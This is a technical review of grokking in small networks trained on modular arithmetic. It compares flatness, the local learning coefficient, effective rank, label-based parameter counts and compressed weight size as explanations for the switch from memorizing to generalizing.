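| One layer, modulo 113 | 4,700 | 3,500–5,600 | 4,400 | 1,000–2,800 |
| One layer, modulo 97 | 4,300 | 3,600–5,600 | 2,200 | 950–3,400 |
| Two layers, modulo 113 | 6,600 | 5,400–12,300 | 710 | 570–870 |
| Two layers, modulo 97 | 5,800 | 4,900–11,300 | 1,200 | 530–1,100 |

The ranges cover the different values of ρ. In two-layer networks, the norm separates the groups, with every estimate with weight decay far below every estimate without it. In one-layer networks, the gap nearly closes modulo 97, and the groups overlap modulo 113.

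The overlap also exists between individual networks, not just between averages. At least one network trained with weight decay alone modulo 113 must have had a squared norm of about 4,400 or more, while at least one trained with SAM alone at ρ = 0.4 had 3,500 or less. If the measured networks are the five that generalized, a generalizing network ended with a larger norm than a memorizing one, and no cutoff in the norm could separate the two kinds of network.

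These are the norms at the end of training. Mehendale and Chopra found that the norm can grow after generalization under AdamW, so it may have been lower when the network switched from memorizing to generalizing. The effect of adding weight decay is still clear, but a low final norm can't explain every case of generalization.

### Sharp and flat versions of the same function

The rescaling argument from Dinh and colleagues also applies to networks that generalize, so a small value for the largest Hessian eigenvalue can't be necessary for generalization. Counting sharp directions has the same problem, because rescaling a deeper network can make many eigenvalues large at once. Measuring the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low doesn't help either. In a network with one hidden layer, that volume is infinite around every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, so all such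 minima are equally flat by this measure.

Dinh and colleagues also objected that describing the same network with different coordinates changes its curvature. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) answer this objection in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. Curvature depends on how one measures distance between parameter settings. If the rule for measuring distance changes along with the coordinates, the Hessian's eigenvalues, trace and determinant stay the same. This doesn't help with rescaling, where the coordinates stay fixed and the network moves to a different point. Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to future work.

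The other reply is Granziol's practical point that rescaling changes gradients as much as it changes the Hessian, and gradient descent works anyway. Training never reaches most of the artificially sharp versions of a network, so flatness could still predict generalization among the networks it does reach. But even measures that rescaling can't change predict generalization inconsistently among trained networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several of these measures on modern image and language networks. In multiple cases, the sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution than the training data.

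### Choosing the solution or changing the speed

The experiments give no good reason to use flatness as the complexity term that decides between memorizing and generalizing. Very flat networks kept memorizing in Harwani's runs, and networks with high relative flatness generalized in both papers. The exact relative flatness might still separate the two solutions if it is compared between networks of equal confidence. Opazo also regards whether relative flatness is necessary as unresolved. In the modular addition networks Opazo measured, even the corrected bound was more than 100 times the exact value.

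There is better evidence that SAM changes the speed of the switch, at least in one-layer networks that also have weight decay. This would change the predicted time of the switch but not its direction or the critical dataset size. Researchers could test this by repeating the ungrokking experiment with weight decay alone and with SAM added. If SAM affects only the speed, both groups of networks should lose the rule at the same dataset size. A different size would mean that SAM also affects which solution training favors.

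## The local learning coefficient on modular addition

Rescaling a network's layers can change its flatness without changing its predictions, but it doesn't change the local learning coefficient (LLC). That makes the LLC more promising than flatness as a complexity term for explaining grokking. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC in a small network that groks modular addition, then estimated it throughout training. Taken at face value, the formulas rank the generalizing solution as more complex than the memorizing one, but the estimates rank it as simpler.

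### Half the number of distinguishable directions

The network adds two numbers a and b modulo a prime p. Its input x is a list of 2p entries, all zero except for two 1s that mark a and b. Each of K hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of the input and squares it, and the output for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of the results:

output for c = Σⱼ v_cj · (wⱼ·x)²

The network has no biases and trains on a squared-error loss that is unaffected by constant shifts in each output. In the main example, p = 53 and K = 1,024, and the network trains on 40% of the addition table, or about 1,124 of its 2,809 equations.

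Near a solution, some parameter changes alter the network's outputs, while others cancel out and leave the outputs the same. As in the hand-built ReLU network, the LLC is half the number of independent directions that alter the outputs, because the parameters can move only about √ε along each before the loss rises by ε.

This rule holds only if the number of distinguishable directions is the same at every nearby solution. It fails, for example, for the loss u²v² at the origin. Changing u or v alone from there doesn't raise the loss, so the rule would give an LLC of zero. The actual LLC is ½, because the zero-loss settings form two crossing lines. Cullen and colleagues impose conditions that exclude such cases.

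Their formula for the memorizing stage builds on *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), in which Tian describes an early period when the output weights fit the training data and the hidden neurons barely change. Cullen and colleagues treat the hidden neurons as frozen at random values and count only the output weights. For each answer, the number of distinguishable directions is the number of neurons with linearly independent activations. They place this number between 2p − 1 and K, so

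p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

In the late stage, the hidden neurons learn too. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, but doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the outputs the same. That removes one direction per neuron, so

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing bounds are about 2,783 and 27,136, and the late value is 80,896, almost three times the upper bound. This ratio is nearly the same for any modulus and width. The late value is also within 1% of 81,408, which is half the number of parameters and would be the LLC of a regular model of the same size. If these values were the complexity terms, a Bayesian learner choosing between two solutions with equal loss would favor the memorizing one, and the LLC could not explain why networks grok.

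### Why the formulas are not comparable

The memorizing formula leaves out the hidden neurons' incoming weights, which make up two thirds of the network's parameters, while the late formula includes them. Letting those weights vary at the memorizing solution could add distinguishable directions but not remove any.

The memorizing solution's LLC is also at the top of its range in this example. Squared sums of these inputs can produce any function of a and b, so 1,024 random neurons have linearly independent activations on the 1,124 training equations. The LLC with the hidden neurons frozen is therefore 27,136.

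The late formula, by contrast, counts too many directions. It treats every change in the network's quadratic expressions as distinguishable, including changes to products of two different values of a. These products are always zero because each input marks only one value of a. The formula counts 161,792 directions, but the network can have at most 148,877 distinguishable ones, because it has 53 outputs on each of 2,809 possible inputs.

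The limit is tighter on the training set, which has only about 59,572 outputs. Half of that is 29,786, so if we count directions on the training loss, the generalizing solution's value can be at most 10% higher than the memorizing solution's, which rules out the threefold gap between the formulas there.

Cullen and colleagues come closest to resolving the conflict by replacing K with an effective width, K_eff, which is smaller than K if some neurons are inactive or redundant. Each neuron counted in K_eff adds 79 to the LLC when p = 53, so the generalizing solution's LLC falls below 27,136 if K_eff is 343 or less, and below the lower memorizing bound if K_eff is 35 or less.

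An idealized generalizing solution satisfies the weaker of these conditions. Suppose each hidden neuron responds to a single frequency, as in the algorithm that treats numbers as angles. Each neuron's weighted sum then combines four waves, a sine and a cosine for each of a and b. The square of this sum contains at most ten different products, so at most ten neurons per frequency can be independent. There are 26 frequencies modulo 53, so K_eff is at most 260 and the formula gives at most 20,540.

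Freezing the hidden neurons in both solutions gives a more direct comparison. Of the ten possible combinations of products per frequency, two are constant and don't affect the loss. The other eight give at most 208 independent activations across the 26 frequencies, however wide the network is. The generalizing solution's LLC is then at most 5,512 (53 × 208/2), about a fifth of the memorizing solution's.

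| What varies | Memorizing | Generalizing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights for memorizing, all weights for generalizing | 2,783 to 27,136 | 80,896 | Cullen and colleagues |
| Output weights for both | 27,136 | at most 5,512 | direct calculation, one frequency per neuron |
| All weights for both, counted on the training set | 27,136 to 29,786 | at most 29,786 | direct calculation |

The proof of the memorizing formula also assumes that the frozen network fits the whole addition table, including the test equations, but a network that did so would generalize. In the main example, 1,024 frozen neurons usually can't fit even the 1,124 training equations exactly, so a network that does fit them must have changed its hidden neurons somewhat.

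In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a simpler model with one weight for each pair of frequencies. They describe half the number of nonzero weights as a proxy for the LLC, but do not claim that it is the LLC of their transformer. This proxy is p²/2 for memorizing, if it uses every pair, and p/2 for addition, which needs only matching frequencies. For p = 97, these values are about 4,705 and 49. However, the training objective directly penalizes the number of nonzero weights, so the model assumes the preference for simplicity that it is meant to illustrate.

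### Estimates during training

Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling parameters near the current ones and measuring how much the training loss rose. The estimate closely followed the validation loss, peaking during training and then falling as the network generalized. The pattern also appeared with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The estimate used no test data, so its fall reflects a change in the training loss around the network's parameters.

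The absolute LLC estimates are much less informative than their relative values. Cullen and colleagues found that changing only the sampler's settings changed the estimates for the same trained network by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values. Their measurements can show that the LLC estimate fell, but not whether the generalizing solution's LLC is close to 80,896 or to 5,512.

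Researchers can check the sampling method on models whose LLC is known. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) estimated the LLC for a family of small linear networks to within about 1% of the exact values on average, but they had used those values to tune the sampler. Researchers can't tune it this way for modular addition, because the exact LLC is unknown.

In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with higher learning rates had lower LLC peaks and less severe grokking. They suggest that large steps steer the network away from regions with a high LLC. They measured severity by the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the run, but set it to zero for any run that ended below 95% validation accuracy, so a network that never generalizes gets the same score as one that generalizes without delay.

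A high learning rate may shorten the delay before generalization on a large dataset, but on a small one it can leave the network memorizing. Tian trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 127. They generalized at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorized at 0.005. Tian explains that both kinds of solution can exist near the critical dataset size, and that small steps keep the network in the region that leads to the generalizing one.

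### Growth with width

Cullen and colleagues found that, at a fixed modulus, the final LLC estimate grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width generalized. They conclude that a wide network's solution is not simply a small network's solution with spare neurons added.

This result rules out an effective width that is the same in every network, but not one that is a fixed fraction of K. If about a third of the neurons or fewer counted toward the effective width, the late formula would stay below pK/2 at every width. The idealized solution with one frequency per neuron fits the result less well, because its effective width cannot grow beyond 260. Trained networks may mix frequencies within neurons, or the sampler's estimate may depend on features of the loss that don't affect the exact LLC.

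Shirodkar and Narayanan found that the LLC estimate did not grow with width in one-layer transformers trained on modular addition. Its correlation with width was close to zero. They trained networks of width 32, 64, 128 and 256 with 30 seeds each, and 101 of the 120 networks grokked. Sampling nine times as long at width 128 reduced the standard deviation of the estimate across seeds only from 80 to 76, so most of the spread came from differences between the trained networks. Their architecture and loss differed from those of Cullen and colleagues, so both results could be correct.

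How the LLC depends on width affects the predicted critical dataset size, above which the generalizing solution is simpler than the memorizing one. In a wide enough network, the number of training outputs limits the memorizing solution's LLC, so extra neurons can't raise it. If the generalizing solution's LLC keeps growing with width, the critical dataset size should grow too, but if it stays flat, the critical size should stay the same. Repeating the ungrokking experiments at several widths would distinguish these predictions.

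### Why the Hessian trace and the LLC can separate

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the Hessian trace, which they treat as a measure of average curvature. They interpret a fall in the trace during grokking, like a fall in the LLC, as a move to a flatter region.

The two measures can still move in opposite directions, because the trace adds up curvature, whereas the LLC counts the directions that have it. If the loss is quadratic and the sampler has converged, the LLC estimate is half the smooth effective parameter count, ½Σ h/(h + a). The sampler's settings determine a, which is 1/6 for the settings Cullen and colleagues used. Suppose a network starts with 100 eigenvalues of 1 and ends with 10 eigenvalues of 20:

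| | Hessian trace | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 eigenvalues of 1 | 100 | 42.9 |
| 10 eigenvalues of 20 | 200 | 5.0 |

The trace doubles while the LLC estimate falls by almost 90%. A uniform increase in curvature could not cause this, because every term h/(h + a) grows with h. At a minimum, the two changes together would therefore mean that the network's curvature was becoming concentrated in fewer directions.

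The trace is also harder to interpret away from a minimum, where positive and negative curvatures can cancel. Cullen and colleagues give the example x² − y², which has a trace of zero at the origin although it curves up along x and down along y. A rising trace could therefore mean that negative curvature has disappeared. Measuring the individual eigenvalues before and after generalization would distinguish this from a concentration of curvature.

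### Separate estimates for memorizing and generalizing networks

Before Cullen and colleagues' work, a 2023 hackathon project trained networks that could only memorize and compared them with networks that had generalized. For networks that had learned modular addition, with moduli p up to 53, the LLC estimate was close to 8p, twice the 4p expected for the smallest generalizing solution. At p = 53, the estimates were within about 10% of each other, even though the networks used between four and seven frequencies.

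The memorizing networks learned tables of random answers that stayed the same when a and b were swapped. With 80% of each table as training data, the LLC estimate was close to the number of training examples, 0.8p², plus a constant. This held for tables up to p = 25, but less well for larger ones. Ignoring the constant, the LLC at p = 23 is about 423 for memorizing and 184 for generalizing. The two values are equal at p = 10, and memorizing would be simpler for smaller p.

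These relations also suggest a critical dataset size. If the memorizing solution's LLC equals the number of training examples, the memorizing and generalizing solutions have equal LLCs at 8p examples. For p = 113, that is 904 examples, within the range of 800 to 1,000 where the transformers that Varma and colleagues trained stopped generalizing. The match may be a coincidence, since the networks were different and the LLC estimates for memorizing solutions come from much smaller tables.

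Varying the modulus p would be a stronger test, because the 2023 estimates imply a critical size proportional to p, while Tian's theory implies p log p. Between p = 23 and p = 127, the critical size should grow by a factor of 5.5 under the LLC estimates and about 8.5 under Tian's theory.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, followed up on the project by training 500 networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 53. Only 168 grokked. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after generalization and combined it with the loss to get the Bayesian score, nL + λ log n. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in this score.

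The slope on modular addition had the predicted sign, but the fit was weak. In a second experiment on small networks that compress their inputs, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified the switches. The hypothesis is modeled on chemical reaction rates, which depend on the energy barrier between two states as well as on temperature. The scores of the two solutions don't measure the height of that barrier, and Lakkapragada leaves estimating it to future work.

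Lakkapragada also mentions a case in which the LLC gave the opposite ranking. On a task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalized using sines and cosines as inputs. A lower LLC therefore doesn't always identify the generalizing model when the architectures differ, as they did here. The comparison doesn't show that memorizing solutions would have a lower LLC within either architecture.

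### What a trajectory reveals about preference

The accuracy-complexity explanation of grokking predicts that the LLC will fall while training loss stays nearly constant. If the LLC had reliably risen instead, the complexity term could not have favored the generalizing solution. The fall in Cullen and colleagues' trajectories therefore supports ranking the generalizing solution as simpler, at least for their networks and sampler settings.

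The trajectories are weaker evidence that a low LLC causes the switch, because other quantities fall at about the same time. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the parameter norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 runs with a clear delay, and the median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42. The speed at which the norm fell predicted when a network would generalize, but the size of the norm at memorization did not. A causal test would have to change the LLC while holding the norm fixed, or the reverse.

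The LLC does not fall in every case of grokking. Shirodkar and Narayanan trained networks on sparse parity, the type of task Pearce and colleagues used with strings of 1s and 0s. The LLC estimate stayed on a plateau during and after generalization, while measures derived from the network's activations and gradients fell by many orders of magnitude.

A trajectory also covers only the solutions that training reaches. The LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a network at its LLC peak may still be moving through parameter space. Even if the network has settled, another memorizing solution may have a lower LLC. To establish which kind of solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, one would need to compare the best solution of each kind, including any that gradient descent didn't reach.

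Finally, each trajectory uses a fixed dataset size. When two solutions have equal loss and fixed LLCs, the sign of Δλ log n is the same for every n above 1, so one trajectory cannot locate a critical dataset size. Ungrokking, in which a generalizing network starts to memorize when trained on a small dataset, would be a more demanding test. If the LLC determines which solution training favors, it should fall during this switch, and a rise at constant training loss would need another explanation.

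## Effective parameter counts during grokking

Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) depend on how researchers sample parameters around a solution. A simpler way to count the directions a network uses is to look at its weight matrices. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, and its singular values σᵢ are these stretch factors. The effective rank summarizes how evenly they are spread:

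effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ

Two examples show how it works:

- Singular values 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.
- Singular values 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.75.

Some researchers square the singular values first, which lowers the second figure to 1.38, so effective ranks from different papers are not always comparable.

Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change its effective rank, but rescaling individual neurons can. Suppose two ReLU neurons without biases each receive a different input with weight 1. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but lowers the effective rank of the incoming weight matrix from 2 to 1.36.

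### Rank before and after generalization

Mehendale and Chopra tracked effective rank in their one-layer transformers and in their network with one hidden layer. In the transformers, they focused on the matrix that feeds the block of ReLU neurons. By step 4,000, weight decay had shrunk the random starting weights to 2% of their size, which lowered the effective rank whether or not the network later generalized, so they measured the fall from that step onward. Effective rank fell by an average of 60% in the 29 transformers that grokked and by between 15% and 23% in the seven that only memorized.

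Six of those seven networks had weaker weight decay, which could have affected the comparison. But the seventh had the same weight decay as the networks that grokked, and its effective rank fell by only 15%. The timing also links low rank to generalization. Every transformer that grokked had memorized its training data within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after a transformer reached that accuracy, however late it did so.

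In the network with one hidden layer, by contrast, effective rank was almost the same before the switch and just after it. It was about 116 both at step 8,000, when test accuracy was below 5%, and at step 12,500, when test accuracy was about 96%. By step 100,000 it had fallen by about 10%, to 104, compared with a fall of about 1% in networks trained on random labels. This fall accompanied the growing norm described earlier and depended on the optimizer. When AdamW's constant ε was raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, the final effective rank was about 118.

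### Directions needed for the answers and for the outputs

Mehendale and Chopra also counted directions by deleting them. They kept only the strongest singular directions of a matrix and found the smallest number that preserved 99% of test accuracy. They then repeated the count with a stricter criterion, that the network's outputs change by no more than 10%. In the network with one hidden layer, the three counts moved in different directions:

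| Step | Effective rank | Directions needed for accuracy | Directions needed for outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000, before generalization | 115.8 | 119.3 | 122.4 |
| 20,000 | 114.4 | 64.9 | 122.3 |
| 100,000 | 104.0 | 89.1 | 127.3 |

Between steps 11,000 and 20,000, the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy fell by almost half, while the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed the same. The correct answer's lead over the best wrong one had grown, so deleting a direction was less likely to change an answer even if it changed the outputs. Later, effective rank fell while both counts rose.

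This network needs so many directions because its training loss required it to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96. Such a target contains every frequency in equal strength, and leaving out one frequency changes the outputs by about 14%, more than the criterion allows. With cross-entropy loss, the number of directions needed for the outputs did fall, to between 70 and 81, but only long after generalization.

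In the transformers, the count based on outputs fell during the switch. At 3,000 steps before the networks reached 95% test accuracy, it was between 27 and 53 per matrix, and it ended between 8 and 13. These networks relied mainly on four frequencies, each of which needs two directions, one for a cosine and one for a sine. Whether the generalizing solution uses few directions therefore depends on the architecture and the loss, even on the same task.

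### Imposing low rank from the start

If a fall in rank caused grokking, limiting the rank in advance might make networks grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, whose shared dimension caps the rank. Factorizing a matrix changes how it trains even without a cap, so the right comparison is a factorized matrix at full rank. These are the results for the matrix feeding the transformer's ReLU neurons, with averages over the runs that grokked:

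| Matrix | Runs that grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Not factorized | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Factorized, full rank | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Rank at most 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Rank at most 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Rank at most 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Rank at most 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

The rank cap never made grokking more reliable, and the only average that showed earlier grokking comes from a single run. Capping the rank of the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, was worse. Only 5 of 20 capped runs grokked, compared with all 5 at full rank.

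The network with one hidden layer grokked after about 12,500 steps with an ordinary first layer, 1,670 steps with a factorized one at full rank, and 4,130 steps with a factorized one whose rank was capped at 32. Without the full-rank factorized control, the cap would appear to speed up grokking threefold, but compared with that control it slows grokking by a factor of about 2.5.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that low rank is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. There is good evidence that imposing low rank does not speed up the switch to generalizing. It is weaker evidence about which solution training favors, because a cap on rank can also prevent training from reaching a solution that would satisfy the cap. The transformer's final solution needed only about 13 directions of the matrix in the table, yet two of five runs failed to grok with a cap of 16. A generalizing solution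 could score better because of its lower rank and still be hard to reach when training is restricted to low-rank weights.

### Rank at the moment of grokking

Most of these comparisons follow a network throughout training. Measuring rank only when test accuracy jumps can give a very different result, as Truong (2026) found in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*. Truong trained small networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with the parameter norm held fixed at values from 1 to 1.4 times the norm at which an unconstrained network groks. Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding, using squared singular values, when test accuracy reached 90% and again after 200,000 steps.

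The first measurement was typically three to five times the second. Two settings for addition show how this can reverse a ranking:

| Allowed norm | Effective rank at grokking | Effective rank after 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 48 | 12 |

The network with the smaller norm has a slightly lower effective rank at grokking, but by the end of training its effective rank is more than three times the other network's. It also stopped at about 99% test accuracy, while the other network reached 100%. Both networks generalize, or nearly do, but the ranking could also reverse in a comparison with a memorizing network. For example, a memorizing network with an effective rank of 30 would look simpler than the larger-norm network at grokking and more complex at the end of training.

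Truong also trained transformers, where the embedding's effective rank at grokking was typically only about 1.3 times its final value. In a smaller experiment, the transformer had completed 87% of its total fall in rank by the time it grokked, compared with 25% when it had layer normalization, which rescales activations inside the network. A checkpoint taken at grokking can therefore make one architecture look more complex than another just because its rank falls later.

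In the networks with a fixed norm, the embedding took about 17,000 to 18,000 steps after grokking to approach its final rank, much longer than the 900-step lag that Mehendale and Chopra reported. However, Mehendale and Chopra timed the steepest part of the fall, while Truong timed the point at which 90% of the fall after grokking was complete. Both results are compatible with a fall that begins around the switch and continues long after it.

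Waiting longer to measure the effective rank does not guarantee a final value. In some of Truong's networks with ordinary weight decay, the rank was about 22 at grokking, held steady for a while, and then dropped to about 4 as the norm roughly doubled.

Among networks that generalize, a lower norm can also go with a higher rank. In Truong's networks with a fixed norm, the final effective rank fell steadily as the allowed norm rose, though Truong found no such relation in the transformers. With ordinary weight decay, stronger decay led to higher final rank in the small networks. In Mehendale and Chopra's network with one hidden layer, the first layer ended with a norm of 1,252 and an effective rank of 98.7 without weight decay. With weight decay of 0.1, it ended with a norm of 748 and an effective rank of 116.7. Both versions had perfect test accuracy, but the one with weight decay is simpler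 by norm and more complex by effective rank.

### Counting how predictions use the training labels

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, had earlier counted effective parameters in grokking networks without using weight matrices or the Hessian. They wrote each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels:

f(x) = Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ + c(x)

Here sᵢ(x) is the weight that the prediction for x puts on the label of training example i, and c(x) is what remains of the untrained network's predictions. They obtained the weights by approximating every training step as linear and adding up the steps. The number of effective parameters on a set of inputs is then

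p = n × average of Σ sᵢ(x)²

where n is the number of training examples. A prediction that averages all n labels equally gives p = 1, and one that copies a single label gives p = n.

This method doesn't require the test labels, and it can give different counts for training and test inputs. Jeffares and colleagues point out that counts based on the Hessian cannot do this, because statisticians derived them for predictions on the training inputs.

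The effective parameter count was also measured in two earlier examples of grokking, a regression task with a quadratic target and a task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s. The second task used 1,000 training images and starting weights six times their usual size. In both, the count on test inputs dropped below the count on training inputs as test error improved. Changing the settings to delay generalization also delayed this gap. Since the norm grows during grokking in the regression task, the pattern doesn't depend on a falling norm.

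The image example may not involve the same kind of switch as modular addition. Jeffares and colleagues note that the large starting weights produced very large initial outputs, which the network then had to shrink. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) attributed the delay in the earlier version of this example to unusual training settings that made the network's internal representations worse early on. On modular addition and similar tasks, they found that representations improved gradually before test accuracy jumped. They measured this partly with another count, the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still usually separate the answers after a random projection of the last hidden layer.

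### Comparing the counts on one network

The hand-built network for x₁x₂ makes it possible to compare these counts directly. Harwani's formulas specify its weights, and the label weights follow if each neuron's output weight comes from averaging the labels of the training examples that activate it. With ten inputs and 512 training examples, direct calculation gives:

| Count | Memorizing | Generalizing, 4 neurons | Generalizing, 512 neurons |
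|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of incoming weights | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Hessian rank | 512 | 36 | 512 |
| Label count, training inputs | 512 | 4 | 512 |
| Label count, unseen inputs | 0 | 4 | 512 |

The first three counts rank the four-neuron solution as simpler than the memorizing one, but the label count on unseen inputs reverses the order. The memorizing network always predicts 0 on unseen inputs, so its predictions there use no labels, while each prediction in the four-neuron solution averages 128 labels.

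The gap between training and test counts also differs from the gap in the experiments by Jeffares and colleagues. Here it is 512 for the memorizing solution and zero for both generalizing ones. A trained network that memorizes usually gives erratic answers on unseen inputs rather than a constant 0, which may explain the difference. Either way, a large gap alone doesn't show that a solution generalizes.

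### From a count to a switch point

Predicting a switch from the memorizing solution to the generalizing one requires the difference in their complexity, measured in nats. Of these measures, only the Hessian rank has an established conversion to nats, because it is twice the LLC in simple cases such as the hand-built network. That conversion still has the problem described earlier for memorizing solutions whose rank grows with the training set.

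Effective rank has no comparable conversion. One could treat it as an exact rank and count the free parameters of a matrix with that rank. A 128 × 512 matrix has 24,000 free parameters at rank 40 and 9,984 at rank 16. At ½ log n nats per parameter and 2,822 training examples, the difference is about 55,700 nats, or 20 per example, more than four times the loss from guessing among 97 answers. But this calculation treats small singular values as zero and assumes that the data determine every remaining parameter. Neither assumption follows from a low effective rank, so for now the measure can indicate at most which solution is simpler, not by how much.

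The label count converts naturally into prediction error. If the labels contain independent noise of variance v and the label weights stay fixed, the noise adds an average variance of vp/n to the predictions, where p is the count and n is the number of training examples. With 512 examples, the predictions pick up 1/128 of the noise variance at a count of 4 and all of it at a count of 512. The count also depends on the training path, so two runs that end at the same parameters can have different counts. A score for comparing parameter settings would need a single value for each setting.

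Counts that agree on the sign can still give different critical dataset sizes. In the hand-built network, the memorizing solution's Hessian rank and training label count grow by one with each example, but its effective rank cannot exceed ten, the number of inputs. The four-neuron solution becomes simpler than the memorizing one above about three examples when measured by effective rank, four by training label count, and 36 by Hessian rank.

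## Compressing trained weights

A network's compressed weights and the program that decompresses them completely describe the network, so their combined length is an upper bound on the length of its shortest description. This length is already in bits, unlike effective rank, which researchers can't use to predict a switch point because it has no established conversion into bits or nats.

Raw weights hardly compress. Networks start from random weights and training adds more randomness, so much of what the weights store is noise, which no program can compress. Before compressing them, researchers therefore discard as much detail as they can without changing the loss by more than a set tolerance, as the JPEG format discards image detail that people barely notice.

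### From weights to a file size

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, used this approach to follow networks through grokking. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a lower-rank approximation by keeping its largest singular values until they make up a fraction τ of the total.
2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a bin width Δ.
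3. Reject the result if the training loss has changed by ε or more.
4. Otherwise, compress the rounded numbers with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the file size.
5. Repeat with other values of τ and Δ, and keep the smallest file.

Rounding helps compression because it creates repeated values. With Δ = 0.5, the weights 0.52, −0.49, 0.03 and −0.01 become 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. Lowering a matrix's rank saves space only if the rank falls far enough. A 128 × 512 matrix contains 65,536 numbers, while its factors at rank k contain 640k, so the factors take less space only up to rank 102. Above that rank, the procedure keeps the original matrix.

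The main results use a generous tolerance, ε = 1. If the loss is in nats, a network that assigned probability 1 to every correct training answer could assign each one only about 37% after compression and still be within the tolerance. In principle, the best tolerance minimizes the compressed size plus the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the training data.

DeMoss and colleagues also trained networks to be compressible. They added a penalty of 0.1 times the spectral entropy (the logarithm of the effective rank), which favors matrices with a few dominant singular values. They also added fresh random noise to the weights at every training step, which stops the network from relying on detail finer than the noise. They trained with AdamW and weight decay.

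Weight decay saves bits by reducing the range of the weights, and noise saves bits by making their precision coarser. A weight with a given range and precision (the smallest usable step) stores about log₂(range/precision) bits, which is 6.6 bits for a range of 1 and a precision of 0.01. Halving the range or doubling the step saves one bit per weight.

### Complexity during grokking

The experiments used transformers trained on the four arithmetic operations modulo 113. For addition and multiplication, the networks had one layer and trained on 20% of the table. For subtraction and division, they had two layers and trained on 30%. With the full set of penalties, the compressed size, averaged over six seeds, rose during memorization and fell as test accuracy improved. Without regularization, it rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalized.

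How clearly this pattern appears depends on how much noise the procedure removes. When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 directly to the weights, the files were 30 to 40 times larger than with the full procedure, and their size barely changed during training. Rounding without the low-rank step produced files about twice as large as with the full procedure. The rise and fall was still visible in networks trained with the full set of penalties, but not on addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. Changing the tolerance ε changed the file sizes but not the pattern.

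The comparison with unregularized networks doesn't separate the effect of generalization from that of regularization. Regularization seems to make weights easier to compress even in a network that only memorizes, since effective rank fell early in Mehendale and Chopra's runs. The spectral penalty makes the problem worse because it lowers the rank of the weights, which the first step of the compression exploits. A better control would be a network trained with the same penalties on random labels. If its compressed size fell as much, the fall could not be evidence that the generalizing solution is simpler.

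The experiments also don't show that the spectral penalty causes grokking, because all the regularized networks grokked, including those with weight decay alone. Even when a training objective favors short descriptions, training may not find one. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* constructs such an objective for transformers. On an algorithmic task, the objective favored a simple solution that generalized well, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find it.

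### File sizes and lists of answers

The absolute file sizes are too large to predict a switch point. A one-layer transformer of this size has roughly 220,000 parameters, which take up about 880 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A 40-fold reduction would leave 22 kilobytes, or 176,000 bits. Listing just the answers to the 2,554 training equations for addition takes only about 17,400 bits, at log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits each.

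By this rough calculation, the list would become longer than the compressed network only at about 26,000 training equations, twice as many as exist modulo 113. Taken literally, the score would therefore favor memorizing on every possible dataset. The comparison is unfair because the memorizing solution is written as a list and the generalizing one as network weights. A program for modular addition would be much shorter than the list. A fair comparison has to encode both solutions the same way, and even then, loose upper limits on the two lengths do not limit the difference between them.

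DeMoss and colleagues also got a loose bound when they used their file sizes to bound test error theoretically. The bound is the training error plus a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of description length to the number of examples. None of their networks compressed enough for the bound to be useful, though those trained with the spectral penalty came closest.

### The case against norm and parameter count

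In a web summary of their paper, DeMoss and colleagues explain why they rejected two simpler measures of complexity. The number of parameters stays fixed during training, even though what the network has learned changes. The norm of the weights does change, but it ranks a network whose weights are all 10 as more complex than one whose weights are all 1, although both are equally easy to describe. Weight decay can also leave the norm small while the weights still store information in their fine detail.

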